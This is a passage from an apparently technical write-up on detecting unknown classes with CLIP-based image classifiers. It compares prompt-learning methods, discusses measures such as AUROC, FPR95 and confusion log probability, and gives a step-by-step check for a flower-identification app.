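| Dataset | CLIP, written prompt | CoOp | CoCoOp | DeCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Flowers | 84.92% | 78.06% | 79.63% | 95.75% |
| Food-101 | 89.88% | 87.53% | 88.19% | 97.59% |

Compared with an ordinary prompt that needs no training images, CoOp lowers AUROC by almost 7 points on Oxford Flowers and by more than 2 on Food-101. Training should raise the scores of flowers from known classes, so the scores of many flowers from unknown classes have probably risen even more. AUROC alone cannot confirm this, because it measures only the order of the scores. It is unclear how Zhou and colleagues split the classes, but this matters less here because all the methods were evaluated on the same test.

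DeCoOp, the paper's own method, avoids the decline. It treats some of the listed classes as unknown during training, which probably helps. It also has access to the names of the unlisted classes, which may help too.

### Forcing a closer match

FA, the method by Lu and colleagues, changes the training loss so that the learned prompts have to fit the photographs better than the written ones do. It keeps two versions of each prompt, a fixed one with the words "a photo of a" and a learnable one that starts out identical. With $s_j^f$ for an image's similarity to the learnable prompt of class $j$ and $s_j^o$ for its similarity to the original, the loss for a photograph of class $c$ is

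$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_c^f/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j^f/\tau) + R \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j^o/\tau)}$$

Lu and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and $R$ to 3, so each original prompt counts three times. With $R = 0$, the loss has the same form as CoOp's.

As a side effect, FA can lower its loss just by learning what all the listed flowers have in common. Suppose training raises a photograph's similarity to all 51 learnable prompts by the same amount. CoOp's loss doesn't change, because the softmax cancels the increase, but FA's loss falls, because the similarities to the original prompts stay the same.

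The scoring rule preserves this common part. It uses the same denominator at temperature 1, and its numerator is based on the highest similarity to any prompt of either kind. By the approximation used for MCM, and provided that the best match is a learnable prompt, the score ranks images by

$$s_{\max}^f - \frac{\bar{s}^f + 3\bar{s}^o}{4}$$

where $\bar{s}^f$ and $\bar{s}^o$ are the mean similarities to the learnable and the original prompts. If a photograph's similarity to every learnable prompt rises by 0.04, this score rises by 0.03. A listed mallow and an unlisted tree mallow could both get the full increase, while a car should get little of it.

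That would explain why FA rejects unrelated images so well but still accepts about a fifth of iNaturalist's wild plants as known flowers. Lu and colleagues did not test FA on held-out flowers or dishes, and its success on unrelated images is no evidence that it avoids CoOp's problem with unlisted classes that are closely related to the known ones.

### Artificial unknown images

Neither CoOp nor FA uses images of unknown classes during training. Other methods create substitutes from the labelled photographs. LoCoOp uses background regions that have nothing to do with the class, such as grass, soil or a fence in a picture of a foxglove. It trains the prompts so that these regions match no class in particular. ID-like instead finds samples close to the known classes and learns additional text vectors to represent them.

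Lu and colleagues compared these methods using ImageNet-1K as the known set and 16 images per class. The first three rows use MCM-type scores.

| Method | FPR95, four usual unrelated sets | FPR95, NINCO | AUROC, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 37.89% | 78.00% | 73.00% |
| LoCoOp | 34.47% | 77.96% | 72.78% |
| FA | 29.07% | 70.44% | 77.77% |
| ID-like | 41.18% | 78.93% | 69.32% |

LoCoOp detects the usual unrelated images better than CoOp does, but not the harder ones in NINCO. The background regions it uses in training are probably good substitutes for photographs of forests and fabrics, but poor ones for objects that resemble a known class. They would be even less useful for detecting flowers from unknown classes, which often appear against the same grass as the known ones.

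ID-like is designed to detect unknowns that resemble the known classes, but it has the lowest AUROC on NINCO. Its AUROC there was higher, at 76.02%, with only one photograph per class, so more labelled images don't reliably improve the artificial ones. None of these comparisons holds out classes from a fine-grained dataset.

MixOE, a 2021 method for ordinary classifiers, trains them on blends of known and unrelated images so that they become less confident as the unrelated image's share grows. For a blend that is 70% mallow, the target gives 70% of the probability to "mallow" and spreads the other 30% evenly over all the classes. MixOE's tests held out classes of birds, cars, butterflies and aircraft, which makes it an early attempt at the fine-grained problem. But a mallow blended with a street scene doesn't look much like a tree mallow, so the blends may not teach the classifier which details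 of the petals or leaves to use.

SynOOD (2025) applies the idea to CLIP with more realistic pictures. It uses an image generator to repaint parts of known photographs, steers the results towards the boundary between known and unknown classes, and fine-tunes CLIP on them. For a flower identifier, it would be hard to decide what the repainted flower is. If the generator changes a mallow's petals slightly, the result could resemble a tree mallow or still look like a mallow. Training the detector to reject pictures that still look like mallows would cause it to reject real mallows. A botanist could sort the pictures, but if a botanist is available, photographs of real unlisted species would be more dependable.

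### What the photographs cost

A detector built from class names can cover a new species as soon as someone types its name. With 16 photographs per class, the 51-flower identifier needs 816 photographs before it can start, and someone who knows the species well enough has to label them. Meyer's adapter needed additional labelled images to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 100 combinations.

Some image collection is necessary anyway, because setting a threshold that accepts 95% of known flowers requires a sample of them. But that sample doesn't need species labels, and it can be much smaller than a training set that covers every class.

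The methods also differ in how easily the list of known classes can change. To add foxgloves, the adapter only has to store a few foxglove vectors and the new name. A probe or a fine-tuned ResNet-18 needs retraining, because its probabilities must sum to one across all the classes. The three-part average in *COOkeD* includes both of these trained parts, so both need retraining. It also runs two image encoders on every photograph, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge makes it a poor fit for devices with little computing power.

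## Predicting failure before deployment

A developer with 51 flower names and some labelled photographs cannot test the detector on every flower that users might send, but can measure how accurately CLIP identifies the listed species. The developer can also remove some names from the list and test whether the detector flags photographs of those species as unknown. Both results help predict how the detector will handle unlisted flowers, but are much less informative about unrelated images.

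### Accuracy on the known classes

Closed-set accuracy is the share of photographs a classifier labels correctly when every photograph belongs to a listed class. Zero-shot accuracy is the same measure for CLIP with class prompts. In 2022, Vaze and colleagues found that closed-set accuracy and open-set recognition improve together in ordinary trained classifiers. Meyer recounts that when they trained classifiers with up-to-date methods, simple scores from the classifiers' outputs matched or beat several detectors designed for open-set recognition.

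The link between a model's accuracy and its ability to detect unknown images seems to depend on the kind of unknown image. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han trained the same ResNet-18 network with two different schedules and scored images with MaxLogit. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and six unrelated sets as unknown, the model with 92.99% accuracy had an average AUROC of 90.18%, while the model with 91.02% accuracy reached 95.05%. In their four open-set tests, however, the schedule that gave higher accuracy always gave higher AUROC, though once by only 0.07 points.

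For CLIP, the table sets the zero-shot accuracies that Parashar and colleagues measured beside MCM's AUROC in Cao and colleagues' held-out-class tests.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy | AUROC, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 89.3% | 84.88% |
| Food-101 | 86.2% | 91.75% |
| Stanford Cars | 83.6% | 68.71% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 67.2% | 67.51% |

The two datasets with the highest accuracy also have the highest AUROC, but the two measures are only loosely related. Cars trail dishes by less than 3 points in accuracy but by 23 in AUROC. The correlation is 0.70, but with only four datasets, two unrelated measures would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 30% of the time. Four datasets are enough to show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good detection, but too few to estimate how much detection improves with each point of accuracy.

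The result for cars also looks odd because the two columns come from different models. Parashar and colleagues used OpenCLIP, whereas Cao and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP, which seems to classify cars less accurately. At the smaller ViT-B/32 size, OpenCLIP classifies 79.2% of cars correctly, while Meyer measured 59.7% for OpenAI's model. Accuracy is a useful forecast only if the developer measures it with the same model and prompts as the detector.

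Meyer compared zero-shot accuracy with AUROC on held-out classes for 12 datasets and found a correlation of 0.93. Much of that correlation comes from the datasets at the extremes. CIFAR-10 and Caltech101, both collections of everyday objects, score high on both measures, while the traffic sign and house number datasets score low on both. In the per-dataset results in the thesis's appendix, the correlation is 0.96 across all 12 datasets but 0.80 across the eight in between.

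A straight line fitted to the appendix figures rises by about 0.6 points of AUROC per point of accuracy, and its predictions are typically off by 3 or 4 points. It predicts 74.8% for flowers, where the measured AUROC is 77.3%. The largest error is for cars, where it predicts 70.7% and the measured AUROC is 64.5%. A developer can therefore use accuracy to identify a class list that is likely to fail badly, but accuracy is too coarse for choosing between two lists that score similarly on it.

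CLIP's accuracy on the known classes predicts almost nothing about how well it detects unrelated images. Meyer paired each of the 12 datasets with each of the others, for 132 tests in total, and found a correlation of −0.09 between accuracy and AUROC, using MaxLogit. CLIP named just 52.1% of the birds correctly, but rejecting a house number only requires recognising that it isn't a bird, and the bird detector exceeded 99% AUROC against all 11 other datasets. On CIFAR-10, where CLIP's accuracy was 89.8%, the detector exceeded 99% against only one of the other datasets.

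### Confusion log probability

False acceptances happen when a model mistakes an unlisted class for a listed one. Accuracy doesn't measure these mistakes because it only counts confusions among the listed classes, but confusion log probability (CLP) does. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) introduced CLP to quantify how similar the known and unknown classes are.

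The calculation uses classifiers that can choose among the known and unknown classes together. With $N$ classifiers, where $p_j(k \mid x)$ is the probability that classifier $j$ gives to class $k$ for image $x$, the average probability is

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j(k \mid x)$$

For a set $D$ of unknown images and a set $C_{\text{in}}$ of known classes, CLP is then

$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

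The inner sum is the total probability that CLIP assigns to known classes for an unknown image. Suppose the totals for three photographs of unlisted flowers are 0.50 for a tree mallow, 0.10 for a garden phlox and 0.03 for a toad lily. Their average is 0.21, so CLP is $\log 0.21 = -1.56$. A CLP closer to zero means more confusion and a harder test.

Computing CLP for one unknown class at a time shows which classes are most easily confused with known ones. In the example, it is −0.69 for the tree mallow and −3.51 for the toad lily. Winkens and colleagues plotted these values for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the CIFAR-100 classes as the unknowns. Leopards were near the known classes, which include cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees were far from all the known classes.

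According to Meyer, the original version needed five ResNet-34 classifiers, each trained on all 486 classes in the study, and adding or removing a class changes every value. Meyer's version replaces them with a single zero-shot CLIP classifier, so $N = 1$ and the probabilities come from the usual softmax over the names of the known and unknown classes together. Anyone with the class names and the images can compute this version without training. The temperature has to be low, around 0.01, or CLP hardly depends on the images.

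CLP also depends on the share of classes that are known. If CLIP spread its probability evenly over all the names, CLP would equal the logarithm of that share, which is −0.92 when 40% of the classes are known and −0.69 when half are. In Meyer's held-out-class tests, where 40% were known, CLP ranged from −2.49 to −0.96. For unknown images, CLIP assigned about 8% of the probability to known names in the easiest test and about 38% in the hardest, close to the 40% that an even spread would produce.

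The table shows how well three measures correlated with AUROC in Meyer's experiments. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart the image vectors of the known and unknown classes are. The last column covers held-out-class tests on five datasets, including birds and flowers, in which Meyer blurred the images, brightened them or added artificial snow to them.

| Measure | Unrelated images | Held-out classes | Held-out classes, degraded images |
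|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | −0.05 | −0.94 | −0.92 |
| Zero-shot accuracy | −0.09 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

On clean images, CLP has not been shown to predict better than accuracy, because the difference of 0.01 is too small to confirm with 12 datasets. On degraded images, CLP remains a strong predictor but accuracy does not. Neither helps with unrelated images.

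CLP is bound to succeed to some extent because it uses the same CLIP similarities as the detector. Meyer acknowledges this and the fact that CLP needs images of the unknown classes, which a detector built from names alone is supposed to work without. For a deployed system, a developer can compute CLP only for classes that stand in for the real unknowns.

With such stand-ins, CLP can help decide what to fix. It uses the names of the unknown classes, which the detector doesn't have. If CLIP assigns little probability to the known names for unlisted flowers, but the detector still accepts most of these flowers, CLIP can tell them from the known ones and negative labels might help. If CLP is close to its random-guessing value, even the right names would probably help little, and collecting labelled photographs is a better use of effort.

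### How the choice of classes changes the score

The proportion of hard unknown classes varies from one random split to the next. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 60% on unknown flowers that resemble a known class and 90% on the others. If half of the unknown flowers resemble a known class, the overall AUROC is 75%. If another split raises that share to 70%, the same detector's AUROC on the same dataset falls to 69%. Meyer reports that the choice of split sometimes changed results by more than 10%.

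The Semantic Shift Benchmark, from Vaze and colleagues' 2022 paper, grades unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones, so that results on easy classes don't obscure poor results on hard ones. In the flower example, this would mean reporting the 60% and the 90% separately. The benchmark covers birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet classes, but not flowers or dishes, so the developer of a flower identifier would have to grade the unknown classes, for example by using CLP for each class.

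Papers also differ in how many classes they treat as known. A measure called openness describes this proportion. With $K$ known classes out of $M$ in total, and no separate training classes, it is

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2K}{M + K}}$$

Openness is about 24% for Meyer's splits and between 18% and 19% for Cao and colleagues' halves. A higher value is supposed to mean a harder test, but openness doesn't account for how similar the classes are. Cao and colleagues' tests of dishes and birds have almost the same openness, yet their AUROCs differ by 24 points.

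For a detector built from class names, a shorter list can make the test easier because it may leave out the lookalikes of held-out flowers. If a held-out flower has only one lookalike, that lookalike stays on the list about half the time in an even split, but about 80% of the time if the trial holds out only a fifth of the classes. A trial that removes half of a developer's list may therefore overestimate how well the detector will perform with the full list.

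The variety of the known classes also matters. *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fang and Xue, 2026) splits ImageNet-1K's class list into the first 500 classes, which are mostly natural categories such as animals, and the last 500, which are mostly man-made objects. It tests MCM on each half against the usual four out-of-distribution datasets of plants, scenes and textures.

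| Known classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (100 classes) | 94.48% | 32.58% |
| First half of ImageNet-1K (500 classes) | 96.79% | 14.70% |
| Second half of ImageNet-1K (500 classes) | 88.61% | 49.18% |
| All of ImageNet-1K | 90.77% | 42.74% |

The number of classes isn't decisive, since detection works better on the 500 natural categories than on a list of 100. The choice of classes also matters more than training. After training on 16 labelled photographs per class, the paper's own method still accepts 26.30% of unknown images on the second half, more than MCM accepts on the first half without any training.

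Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to how similar the class prompts are. The average cosine similarity between two prompts is 0.54 in the first half of ImageNet and 0.68 in the second, and they argue that prompts so close together blur the boundaries between classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompts for 101 dishes are presumably close together too, yet MCM rejects almost all of the same unknown images when dishes are the known classes. The man-made objects in the second half also resemble the unknown sets more. Scenes contain furniture and buildings, and the second half includes velvet and honeycomb, which are easy to confuse with close-ups of surfaces.

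### What FPR95 means for 1,000 photographs

Suppose users send 900 photographs of known classes and 100 of unknown ones. With any detector, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images wrongly rejects the other 45. The number of unknown images it catches depends on FPR95. The table uses MCM's results on held-out classes, with a row for dishes against unrelated images.

| Known and unknown classes | FPR95 | Unknown photos caught | All rejected photos | Share of rejections that are right |
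|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes, unrelated images | 1.86% | 98 | 143 | 69% |
| Dishes, held-out dishes | 43.38% | 57 | 102 | 56% |
| Pets, held-out breeds | 63.92% | 36 | 81 | 44% |
| Cars, held-out cars | 83.99% | 16 | 61 | 26% |
| Birds, held-out birds | 83.58% | 16 | 61 | 26% |

Even with a perfect ranking, only 69% of rejections at this threshold would be correct, because the 45 false alarms would remain. For birds, about three in four rejected photographs show a listed species.

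The accepted photographs matter more to most users because these receive a name. Without a detector, 10% of them would show unknown classes. The food detector reduces this to 4.8% (43 of 898). The bird detector reduces it only to 8.9% (84 of 939) and rejects 45 photographs of listed birds in the process.

A stricter threshold catches more unknown birds but also rejects many known ones. If the scores follow the two overlapping bell curves that fitted the bird results, a threshold that accepts 80% of known birds would catch about 42 of the 100 unknown ones. It would also reject 180 known birds, so only 19% of the rejected birds would be unknown.

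The share of unknown photographs matters just as much as the detector. If $\pi$ is that share and $F$ is FPR95 written as a fraction, the share of correct rejections is

$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + 0.05(1-\pi)}$$

The share falls to about 10% for dishes and 3% for birds if only 1% of photographs show unknown classes, and rises to 92% and 77% if half of them do. Published FPR95 figures don't include $\pi$, so the developer has to estimate it from the photographs people send.

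### A check to run on one's own classes

A developer can estimate these figures by treating some of the listed classes as unknown. For the 51-flower identifier, the check could go as follows:

1. Collect labelled photographs of all 51 species, preferably from the app's own users. Measure zero-shot accuracy and list the pairs of species that CLIP confuses most often. Replace poor names, such as "thorn apple", before going further.
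2. Divide the species at random into five groups of about ten. Remove one group's names from the prompts and treat its photographs as unknown. Repeat this for each group, so that every species is unknown once.
3. In each round, set the threshold to accept 95% of the remaining known photographs, and record AUROC and FPR95.
4. For each wrongly accepted photograph, note the listed name that it matched best. If most tree mallows pass as "mallow", the developer could merge the two classes, add labelled photographs or have the app answer with a broader name.
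5. Run a deliberately hard round that holds out one species from each confused pair and keeps the other.
6. Repeat the random rounds with new groups, and look at the worst results as well as the average.
7. Convert FPR95 into numbers of photographs, using a realistic share of unknown ones.

The repetitions matter because single results are noisy. With 100 unknown photographs and a true FPR95 of 43%, chance moves the measured value by about 5 points in either direction, and more if many of the photographs show the same few species. Any setting the developer tunes, such as the temperature or a penalty weight, needs a final test on groups not used for tuning. Meyer warns that choosing the temperature on the test data gives the method information it shouldn't have.

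The developer has to set a new threshold with the full list of names, using photographs of known flowers. At temperature 1, MCM scores can't fall below 0.0244 with the trial's 41 names and can hardly exceed 0.0238 with all 51, so a threshold from the trial would reject everything.

Held-out species are also only stand-ins for the unlisted flowers that users will submit. A list of 51 common garden flowers may contain few close relatives, while users photograph wild species that differ from a listed one by the shape of a leaf. If the developer can get even a few dozen photographs of such species, the test should include them as a group separate from ferns and cars, so that easy rejections don't raise their average.
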